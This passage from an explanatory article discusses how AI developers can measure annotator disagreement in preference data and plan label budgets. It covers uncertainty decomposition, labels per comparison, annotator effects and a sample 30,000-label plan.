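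*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to numerical outcomes. It points out that the vast majority of datasets have only one outcome per input, which gives the total uncertainty but not its two parts.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses a similar name for a different standard. It calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, for every group of examples that receive the same predicted distribution, the mean of that distribution matches the average outcome. A model that predicts 0.7 with zero variance for the whole group above would pass, because 70% of the labels favor A, but it would fail the test by Ciosek and colleagues, which also checks the variance.

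### What more than two labels add

Two labels per comparison are enough to estimate the variance of the true rates, but not their full distribution. Suppose a second group has a rate of 0.8 on 80% of comparisons and 0.3 on the other 20%. Like the group above, it has an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, so their pairs of labels have the same distribution. But A is never the minority choice in the first group, while in the second most people prefer B on one comparison in five, and a model that predicts 0.7 picks the wrong response there.

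A third label per comparison separates the two groups, because all three people choose A 42.7% of the time in the first group and 41.5% in the second. In general, k labels per comparison determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, build a general theory on this. Their model predicts a distribution of possible rates for each input. It is higher-order calibrated if, among inputs with the same predicted distribution, the true rates follow that distribution. The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average across those inputs.

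One of their methods starts with an ordinary trained model. The developer groups inputs by the model's predictions, collects k labels for each input in a sample from each group, and uses the frequency of each possible split as the group's predicted distribution. With few labels, chance alone spreads the splits out, and the error bound shrinks only with the square root of k. For two options, the bound on the average error in the predicted rates is 1/(2√k), which is 0.05 with 100 labels per comparison and 0.35 with two.

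Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty takes less data than learning the full distribution. If the measure of uncertainty is p(1−p), two labels per example are enough, because the formula contains no power of p higher than p². Entropy is not a polynomial in p, so estimating it accurately takes more labels.

On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of human disagreement became more accurate with more labels, and going beyond two clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people could easily identify, but from unusual angles or in close crops. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous. A few, such as one of a cat held by a person, looked clear but had divided annotators.

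### What the guarantees require

The two labels must be independent draws from the same population of annotators. If one person gives both, human disagreement can look like model error. Suppose 70% of people always choose A on the compound-interest comparison and the rest always choose B. A prediction of 0.7 is exactly right, but two labels from one person are both A 70% of the time, compared with 49% for two people chosen independently, so the method would report a missed variance of 0.21. Two annotators who copied the same chatbot could cause the same problem.

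The guarantees also describe averages over groups. In the example, pairs of labels show that the rates have a variance of 0.04 among comparisons with a prediction of 0.7, but they don't identify which comparisons have a rate of 0.9. The comparisons must also resemble the ones used for calibration. Reinforcement learning changes the responses that a language model writes, so a reward model that passed the check on old responses may fail on new ones. A developer would need pairs of labels on the new responses to find out.

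Johnson and colleagues tested their method on images, statements about the digits of π, and a navigation game, and Ahdritz and colleagues tested theirs on image classification. Nobody appears to have tried either method on preference data. MultiPref, with four annotators per comparison, and HelpSteer2, with at least three, already provide suitable data. A developer could count each tie as half a vote for each response and calculate the products of errors for a reward model without collecting new labels.

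### How uncertainty moves from one class to the other

Ahdritz and colleagues trace epistemic uncertainty to inputs that a model treats alike even though their true rates differ. Epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the model, while aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the input contains. Changing the model or the input's contents can change how much uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric, even if people's preferences stay the same.

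Suppose that, in the earlier group with rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the comparisons at 0.5 are divided only because half of the annotators imagine a user who wants a quick answer and half imagine a student with an exam. If annotators knew the purpose, they would all choose A for the user who wants a quick answer and B for the student. The purpose makes no difference to the comparisons at 0.9.

| Situation | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
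|---|---|---|---|
| A small model predicts 0.7 for every comparison | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| A larger model predicts 0.9 and 0.5 correctly | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The input now states the purpose, but the model doesn't use it yet | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| The model has learned to use the purpose | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The larger model removes the epistemic part by distinguishing the two kinds of comparison. Without the purpose, no model could go below 0.17, whatever its size.

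Adding the purpose to the input at first moves 0.125 from the aleatoric column to the epistemic one and leaves the total unchanged, because the labels are now predictable but the model hasn't yet learned to predict them. Pairs of labels would show the change as long as both annotators see the same purpose. Two annotators who used to agree on half of the divided comparisons would now agree on all of them, while the model would still predict an even split.

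## Choosing which labels to collect

A developer with a fixed budget can collect labels on more comparisons, ask more annotators about each comparison, or ask the same annotators again. The best mix depends on what the developer wants to learn. Estimating an average over many comparisons takes only a few labels on each, but measuring how people split on a particular comparison takes many.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built by people and AI together, puts the cost of one human-labeled comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. Each took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes.

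### The best number of labels for an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's responses to an old one's. The answer is an average preference rate over many comparisons. Let n be the number of comparisons and m the number of labels on each, and assume for now that every label comes from a different annotator. The variance of the estimated average is

V = B/n + W/(nm)

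Here B is the variance of the preference rate between comparisons, and W is the average variance of the labels within a comparison. If it costs c₁ to prepare a comparison and c₂ to buy a label, the total cost is

C = n(c₁ + c₂m)

The most precise design for the money has the smallest V × C. Multiplying the two removes n:

V × C = Bc₁ + Wc₂ + Bc₂m + Wc₁/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

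m = √((c₁/c₂) × (W/B))

Survey statisticians have long used this formula. *Two-stage cluster random sampling*, a textbook chapter, applies it to soil surveys to decide how many points to sample in each plot of land.

As an example, take the group of comparisons from the previous section in which half have a preference rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.5. B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. If preparing a comparison and buying a label each cost $0.40, the best m is √4.25, or about 2. A budget of $1,000 then buys:

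| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1.30 points |
| 2 | 833 | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 625 | 1.24 points |
| 5 | 417 | 1.33 points |
| 10 | 227 | 1.58 points |

Collecting one or two labels more or fewer than the best number per comparison reduces precision only slightly. The cost of preparing a comparison relative to the cost of a label matters more. If the developer already has plenty of comparisons and preparing one costs nothing, a single label on each is always best, because spreading the same number of labels over more comparisons shrinks B/n and leaves W/(nm) unchanged. If an expert has to write each task, which costs 20 times as much as a label, the best number is about 9.

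Household surveys are an extreme case. In *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, Aliaga and Ren (2006) report that adding an area costs roughly 20 times as much as adding an interview, and that only about 6% of the variance lies between areas. They recommend about 20 interviews per area.

### Learning how each comparison splits

The standard error of one comparison's preference rate is √(p(1−p)/m), and labels on other comparisons don't reduce it unless a model connects the comparisons. Estimating a 70/30 split to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 81 labels, so the $1,000 budget would cover 30 comparisons. Estimating it to within 20 points takes about 20 labels.

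*Human-in-the-loop* (2023) illustrates this with natural language inference items that had 100 labels each. The researchers kept all 100 labels on some items, 25 on others and five on the rest. The estimated splits were clearly less certain with five labels, while 25 looked almost as good as 100. For a 70/30 split, though, the standard error is still twice as large with 25 labels (0.09) as with 100 (0.05).

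Training a reward model doesn't require this precision on every comparison, because the model can learn from similar ones. A developer needs this precision to conclude that a particular comparison divides people, or to check a model's prediction for it. One compromise, which *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposed, is to collect one label for many examples and several labels for some.

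### Why studies recommend different numbers

Published advice on this question seems contradictory, mainly because the studies had different goals.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) examines how to rank translation systems so that the ranking would hold up if someone repeated the study. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems on 181 documents, with three translators for each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and measured how often a second study agreed with every significant difference found in the first. With the same number of ratings, rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

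The formula predicts this result because systems are ranked by their averages and the study counted the cost of ratings but not of documents. Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, about twice as stable for English to German. A strict rater then affects every system's score, so the effect cancels out in the comparison, as in the emoji study. They caution that their raters were experts and that no item had more than three ratings.

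*Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two binary classifiers. To see why it holds, suppose each label is correct 70% of the time, and the better classifier is right on 55% of the items where the two differ. A single label then favors the better classifier 52% of the time, and a majority vote of three labels favors it 52.8% of the time. The larger margin over 50% halves the number of items needed, but each item needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises by about half.

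*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) examines how much data a test needs to tell two models apart on subjective tasks, such as rating how toxic a comment is. It treats the spread of human answers as the truth that a model should match. In its simulations, one model's answers had the same spread as people's, and the other's were slightly off. With a fixed total number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting a few per item. Even with 1,000 items, detecting the difference by average absolute error took at least 25 annotators per item.

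The choice of error measure explains part of this. Suppose the true preference rate is 0.7, and one model predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.8. Against a single label, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for the correct model and 0.38 for the overconfident one, so the worse model looks better. Against the average of five labels, the errors are 0.173 and 0.167, so the worse model still looks better. With ten labels, the correct model has the lower error, 0.112 against 0.136. Squared error doesn't have this problem. Against a single label, it averages 0.21 for the correct model and 0.22 for the other, so enough comparisons with one label each would identify the better model.

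Homan and colleagues likewise found that the best balance between items and labels per item depends on the measure. More labels per item worked better for average absolute error, while more items worked better for counting the items on which one model beat the other. Their simulations gave each model as many answers per item as there were annotators. Some of the benefit of more annotators per item may therefore come from measuring the models more precisely, which doesn't require more human labels.

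### More labels or more people

The simulations by Homan and colleagues treated every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, annotators judge many items and bring the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much this matters. It repeatedly resampled real datasets in two ways, either drawing annotators separately for each item or keeping each annotator's ratings together across items. As before, the goal was to detect a significant difference between two simulated models, one of which had some of its answers changed at random.

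The table gives the smallest tested budget that was enough and the best number of labels per item at that budget. The conversations come from DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. The comments come from a toxicity dataset in which the same annotators rated all 20 comments in a batch. "Error in the split" compares the distributions of labels, and "accuracy" compares the most common labels.

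| Data and measure | Annotators drawn separately for each item | Annotators tracked across items |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, error in the split | 1,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
| Comments, error in the split | 500 labels, 9 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |
| Conversations, accuracy | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 5,000 labels, 40 per item |
| Comments, accuracy | 500 labels, 1 per item | 2,500 labels, 1 per item |

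When the calculations tracked annotators, the best number of labels per item for measuring the split more than doubled. The best number for accuracy stayed the same, though the comments needed five times the budget. Earlier calculations that ignored annotators' habits were therefore too optimistic.

The exact numbers are less reliable. The study tried only a few values above ten labels per item, and 100 was the largest. At 100 labels per item, a budget of 1,000 labels also covers only ten conversations, too few to represent the many ways a chatbot can be unsafe.

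Because everyone in DICES-350 rated every conversation, the number of labels per item is also the number of people in the panel. The result may therefore show a need for more people, not for more labels on each item. Adding annotators to the variance formula separates the two:

V = B/n + A/a + R/(nm)

A is the variance of annotators' general leanings, a is the total number of annotators, and R is the remaining variance. Suppose B is 0.04, A is 0.01 and R is 0.16, and a developer buys two labels on each of 1,000 comparisons. If five people share the work, the standard error of the average preference rate is 4.6 percentage points. If 100 people share it, the standard error falls to 1.5 points at the same cost per label. With only five people, even an unlimited number of comparisons would leave a standard error of 4.5 points.

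Collecting too few labels from each annotator makes it hard to learn any one person's preferences. MultiPref balances the number of annotators (227) and the number of labels from each (about 184 on average) reasonably well. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that randomly subsampling this dataset could leave some annotators with only one label, which would make any method that relies on annotator identity ineffective.

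### Sending labels where people are likely to differ

A developer can also collect more labels for some comparisons than for others. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), an AI judge first predicts the outcome for each item, and more human labels go to groups of items where the predictions imply more variation. If the predicted chance of a yes is s, the predicted variance is s(1−s). For one of the systems evaluated, human outcomes didn't vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so labels were more useful elsewhere.

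In standard sampling theory, the number of labels should be proportional to the standard deviation. A group of evenly split comparisons would get about 2.3 times as many labels as an equally large group of comparisons split 95/5.

This works only if the judge can predict when people will disagree. In one group of items, scores close to 1 implied almost no variation, so the number of human labels was cut from 25 to five. But the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on preference data was as decisive when annotators were strongly divided as when they agreed, so relying on it could mean collecting too few labels for the comparisons that most need them. Collecting several labels for some randomly chosen comparisons, whatever the judge predicts, would reveal this error.

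### When to average, personalize or ask again

Once a developer has measured the disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule for acting on it. The rule uses two of their quantities, the persistent disagreement τ and the share α of judgments with no real preference behind them. The developer sets a threshold for each:

- If α is above its threshold, ask for more information or don't pick a winner.
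- If α is low and τ is above its threshold, personalize.
- If both are low, "denoise", which means averaging the labels and treating the variation as noise.

Three populations from earlier sections all choose A for the compound-interest comparison 70% of the time. With both thresholds at 0.15, the value used in the paper's tests, the rule treats each one differently:

| Population | τ | α | Action |
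|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on 30% | 0 | 0 | Denoise |
| Three-quarters choose A 90% of the time, and the rest choose B 90% of the time | 0.48 | 0 | Personalize |
| 52% always prefer A, 12% always prefer B, and 36% have no preference | 0.48 | 0.36 | Ask again |

The names of the actions make the rule sound more conclusive than it is. A high τ can come from a shared misunderstanding, which a developer should fix instead of personalizing. A high α can mean that the responses are equally good, in which case asking again wastes money. In the last row, 64% of people have firm preferences, and a developer might want to serve them and also clarify the question. *Data Annotation as Measurement* makes the more general point that problems which look the same in the labels can need different fixes. It lists five sources: error, ambiguity, items that are impossible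 to label, subjectivity and the annotator's identity.

The rule also requires far more data than anyone would collect on one comparison. Let Γ be the margin, the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, and let δ be the acceptable chance of a wrong decision. For one comparison, Saravanan and colleagues prove that these amounts are enough:

Repeat pairs: (32/Γ²) × ln(6/δ)

Single labels: (128/Γ²) × ln(6/δ)

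Labels with a tie option: (2/Γ²) × ln(6/δ)

Suppose a developer wants to choose between three actions for one comparison, with a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error. Then ln(6/0.05) is 4.79, and the developer would need about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single labels and 960 labels with a tie option. Counting two labels per pair, that is nearly 93,000 labels, which would cost between $9,300 and $65,000 at the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

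These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary cases need much less data. For the second population in the table, a normal approximation suggests that about 430 repeat pairs and 430 single labels would be enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The rule reliably chose the right action in the paper's simulations, where each comparison had 512 single labels, at most 64 repeat pairs, and at most 64 labels with a tie option. However, the simulated populations were easy to tell apart because each τ and α was either 0.02 or at least 0.35.

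Even 430 repeat pairs is too many to collect for one comparison, so developers have to pool similar comparisons. Suppose 1,000 comparisons all offer a short and a long answer. For each comparison, one annotator gives two labels and another gives one. If the comparisons all resemble the second population, these 3,000 labels estimate the average τ with a standard error of about 0.04. But the average doesn't show how τ varies within the group. An average of 0.24 could mean that every comparison has moderate persistent disagreement, or that half have a τ of 0.48 and the other half have none.

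### A plan for 30,000 labels

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend starting with a small pilot study and examining the disagreements. Some will come from a badly designed task or unclear instructions, which the developer can fix before paying for more labels. After that, a developer could divide 30,000 labels as follows:

| Part | Labels | Purpose |
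|---|---|---|
| One label on each of 20,000 comparisons | 20,000 | Train the reward model on varied examples |
| Four more annotators on 1,000 of these, chosen at random | 4,000 | Measure splits and check the model's predicted rates |
| A delayed second answer from two of the five annotators on each of the 1,000 | 2,000 | Separate persistent disagreement from within-person variation |
| 200 divided comparisons in four versions, with five new annotators for each version | 4,000 | Measure the effect of omitted context |

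The four versions are those in the randomized experiment on omitted context described earlier.

Every question includes the options "equally good" and "can't compare". Annotators who choose either one then say which response they would pick if they had to, so the labels can still be compared with forced-choice data. When annotators answer a question a second time, at least a week later, they see the responses in reverse order and say whether they remember the pair.

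Each label includes a random annotator ID, the order of the responses, the date and the version of the instructions. If 150 people share the work, each gives about 200 labels, similar to the number per annotator in MultiPref. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. At that rate, the work would take 10 to 15 weeks.

This plan can estimate the average τ for a type of comparison, but it can't classify individual comparisons. If all the comparisons resemble the second population in the earlier table, the average τ across the 1,000 comparisons with repeats has a standard error of about 0.02. For a type with 100 comparisons, such as those where the responses differ mainly in length, the standard error is about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish an average τ of 0.48 from one of 0.1.

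The results should then change what the developer collects next:

- If stating the user's purpose removes most of the disagreement, future labels should record the purpose, and the chatbot should ask for it when it matters.
- If people still disagree when they know the purpose and repeat their own answers later, the developer needs more labels per person, or a setting that lets users choose.
- If people often reverse their own answers, new comparisons are a better purchase than more opinions on the old ones, and soft labels can keep the model from becoming overconfident.
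- If many annotators choose "can't compare", the developer should hire people with the right expertise or rewrite the question.

### Which parts researchers have tested

The case for labeling many items once each is strong when the goal is an average or a ranking. Riley and colleagues tested this approach on real ratings, and the formula explains their result. The case is weaker for training reward models, because neither that study nor the proof about classifiers involved training a model on the labels.

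The evidence for collecting repeats and offering a tie option comes from proofs, simulations and small retests of real people. The full experiment on omitted context apparently hasn't been run. The proportions in the plan are a judgment, and nobody appears to have tested whether a reward model trained on such a mixture beats one trained on 30,000 single labels. A developer could test this by training both and comparing their predicted rates on new comparisons with many annotators each. The model trained on the mixture might well have lower ordinary accuracy, since the mixture covers fewer comparisons, but the mixture's main benefit is information about why people disagree.

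Much of the broad set might not need human labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained on human and AI-generated preference data at equal dollar budgets. With AI-generated data, $200 to $400 was enough to achieve high win rates. Human data needed a budget about a hundred times larger to match the AI-generated data on helpfulness, and never matched it on summarization. One widely used human dataset also performed much worse than another.

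*Skywork-Reward-V2* also used human labels for only a small share of its final dataset, and reports that those labels produced most of the improvement. A developer could therefore use AI for the 20,000 single labels and spend the money on the other three parts, which are meant to show how people differ. AI labels can't replace human labels there, because an AI judge's consistency with itself doesn't show how consistent people are.

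### Should developers preserve disagreement for its own sake?

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that preserving variation in labels should be a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because the variation reflects the plurality of human values. This would go a step beyond the shift they describe in language technology, from treating variation as noise to using it as a signal that improves models. On their argument, the test used so far, that information about disagreement is worth collecting only if it could change what the developer does, is too narrow.

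Xu and colleagues compare choosing annotators to designing a survey. They argue that a developer should first define the population whose values matter, then recruit from all parts of it and publish each annotator's labels, not just the average. They accept that this costs more, and they still count careless clicks and misread instructions as errors.

Kraus and Kroll divide labeling tasks into three types. The first concerns things anyone can observe, such as how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document. These tasks have one right answer, so disagreement is noise. The second requires recognizing a pattern that instructions can define fairly well, though some cases remain ambiguous. The third, which includes deciding whether a remark is sexist, depends on people's own beliefs and experiences, and disagreement on these tasks is information worth keeping.

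Forcing agreement on the third type can produce consistent but useless labels. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which strict definitions led to high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A single comparison can involve all three types. In a response about compound interest, the accuracy of the arithmetic is a matter of fact, explaining every step is a pattern that instructions can define, and how pleasant the response is to read is a matter of taste. A developer can require correct arithmetic and still let users choose the style, but only if annotators judge these qualities separately.

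Safety can also require one policy, even when reasonable people disagree about it. A dangerous answer can harm people other than the user who asked for it, so that user's preferences shouldn't determine whether the model gives it. Personalized refusals would also be easy to evade, because anyone could get a dangerous answer by acting like a user with permissive tastes. Disagreement is still relevant to what the developer's policy should be. In PluriHarms, the majority verdict on some prompts depended on which annotators were on the panel, so a policy based on one small panel may reflect who happened to be hired.

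Xu and colleagues offer courts as a model for such cases. A court has to issue one binding ruling, but it also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later courts can use. A developer could likewise adopt one refusal policy while keeping the minority's labels and reasons, and reopen the question if the minority grows or its reasons prove sound.

This resolves much of the conflict, because a developer can adopt a single policy without deleting the labels that went against it. Keeping labels already bought costs little, although publishing them can expose annotators' views. When no plausible result from additional labels would change the model, however, a developer who values disagreement only as a signal would stop paying for more annotators, while one who accepts Xu's argument would have a reason to continue.
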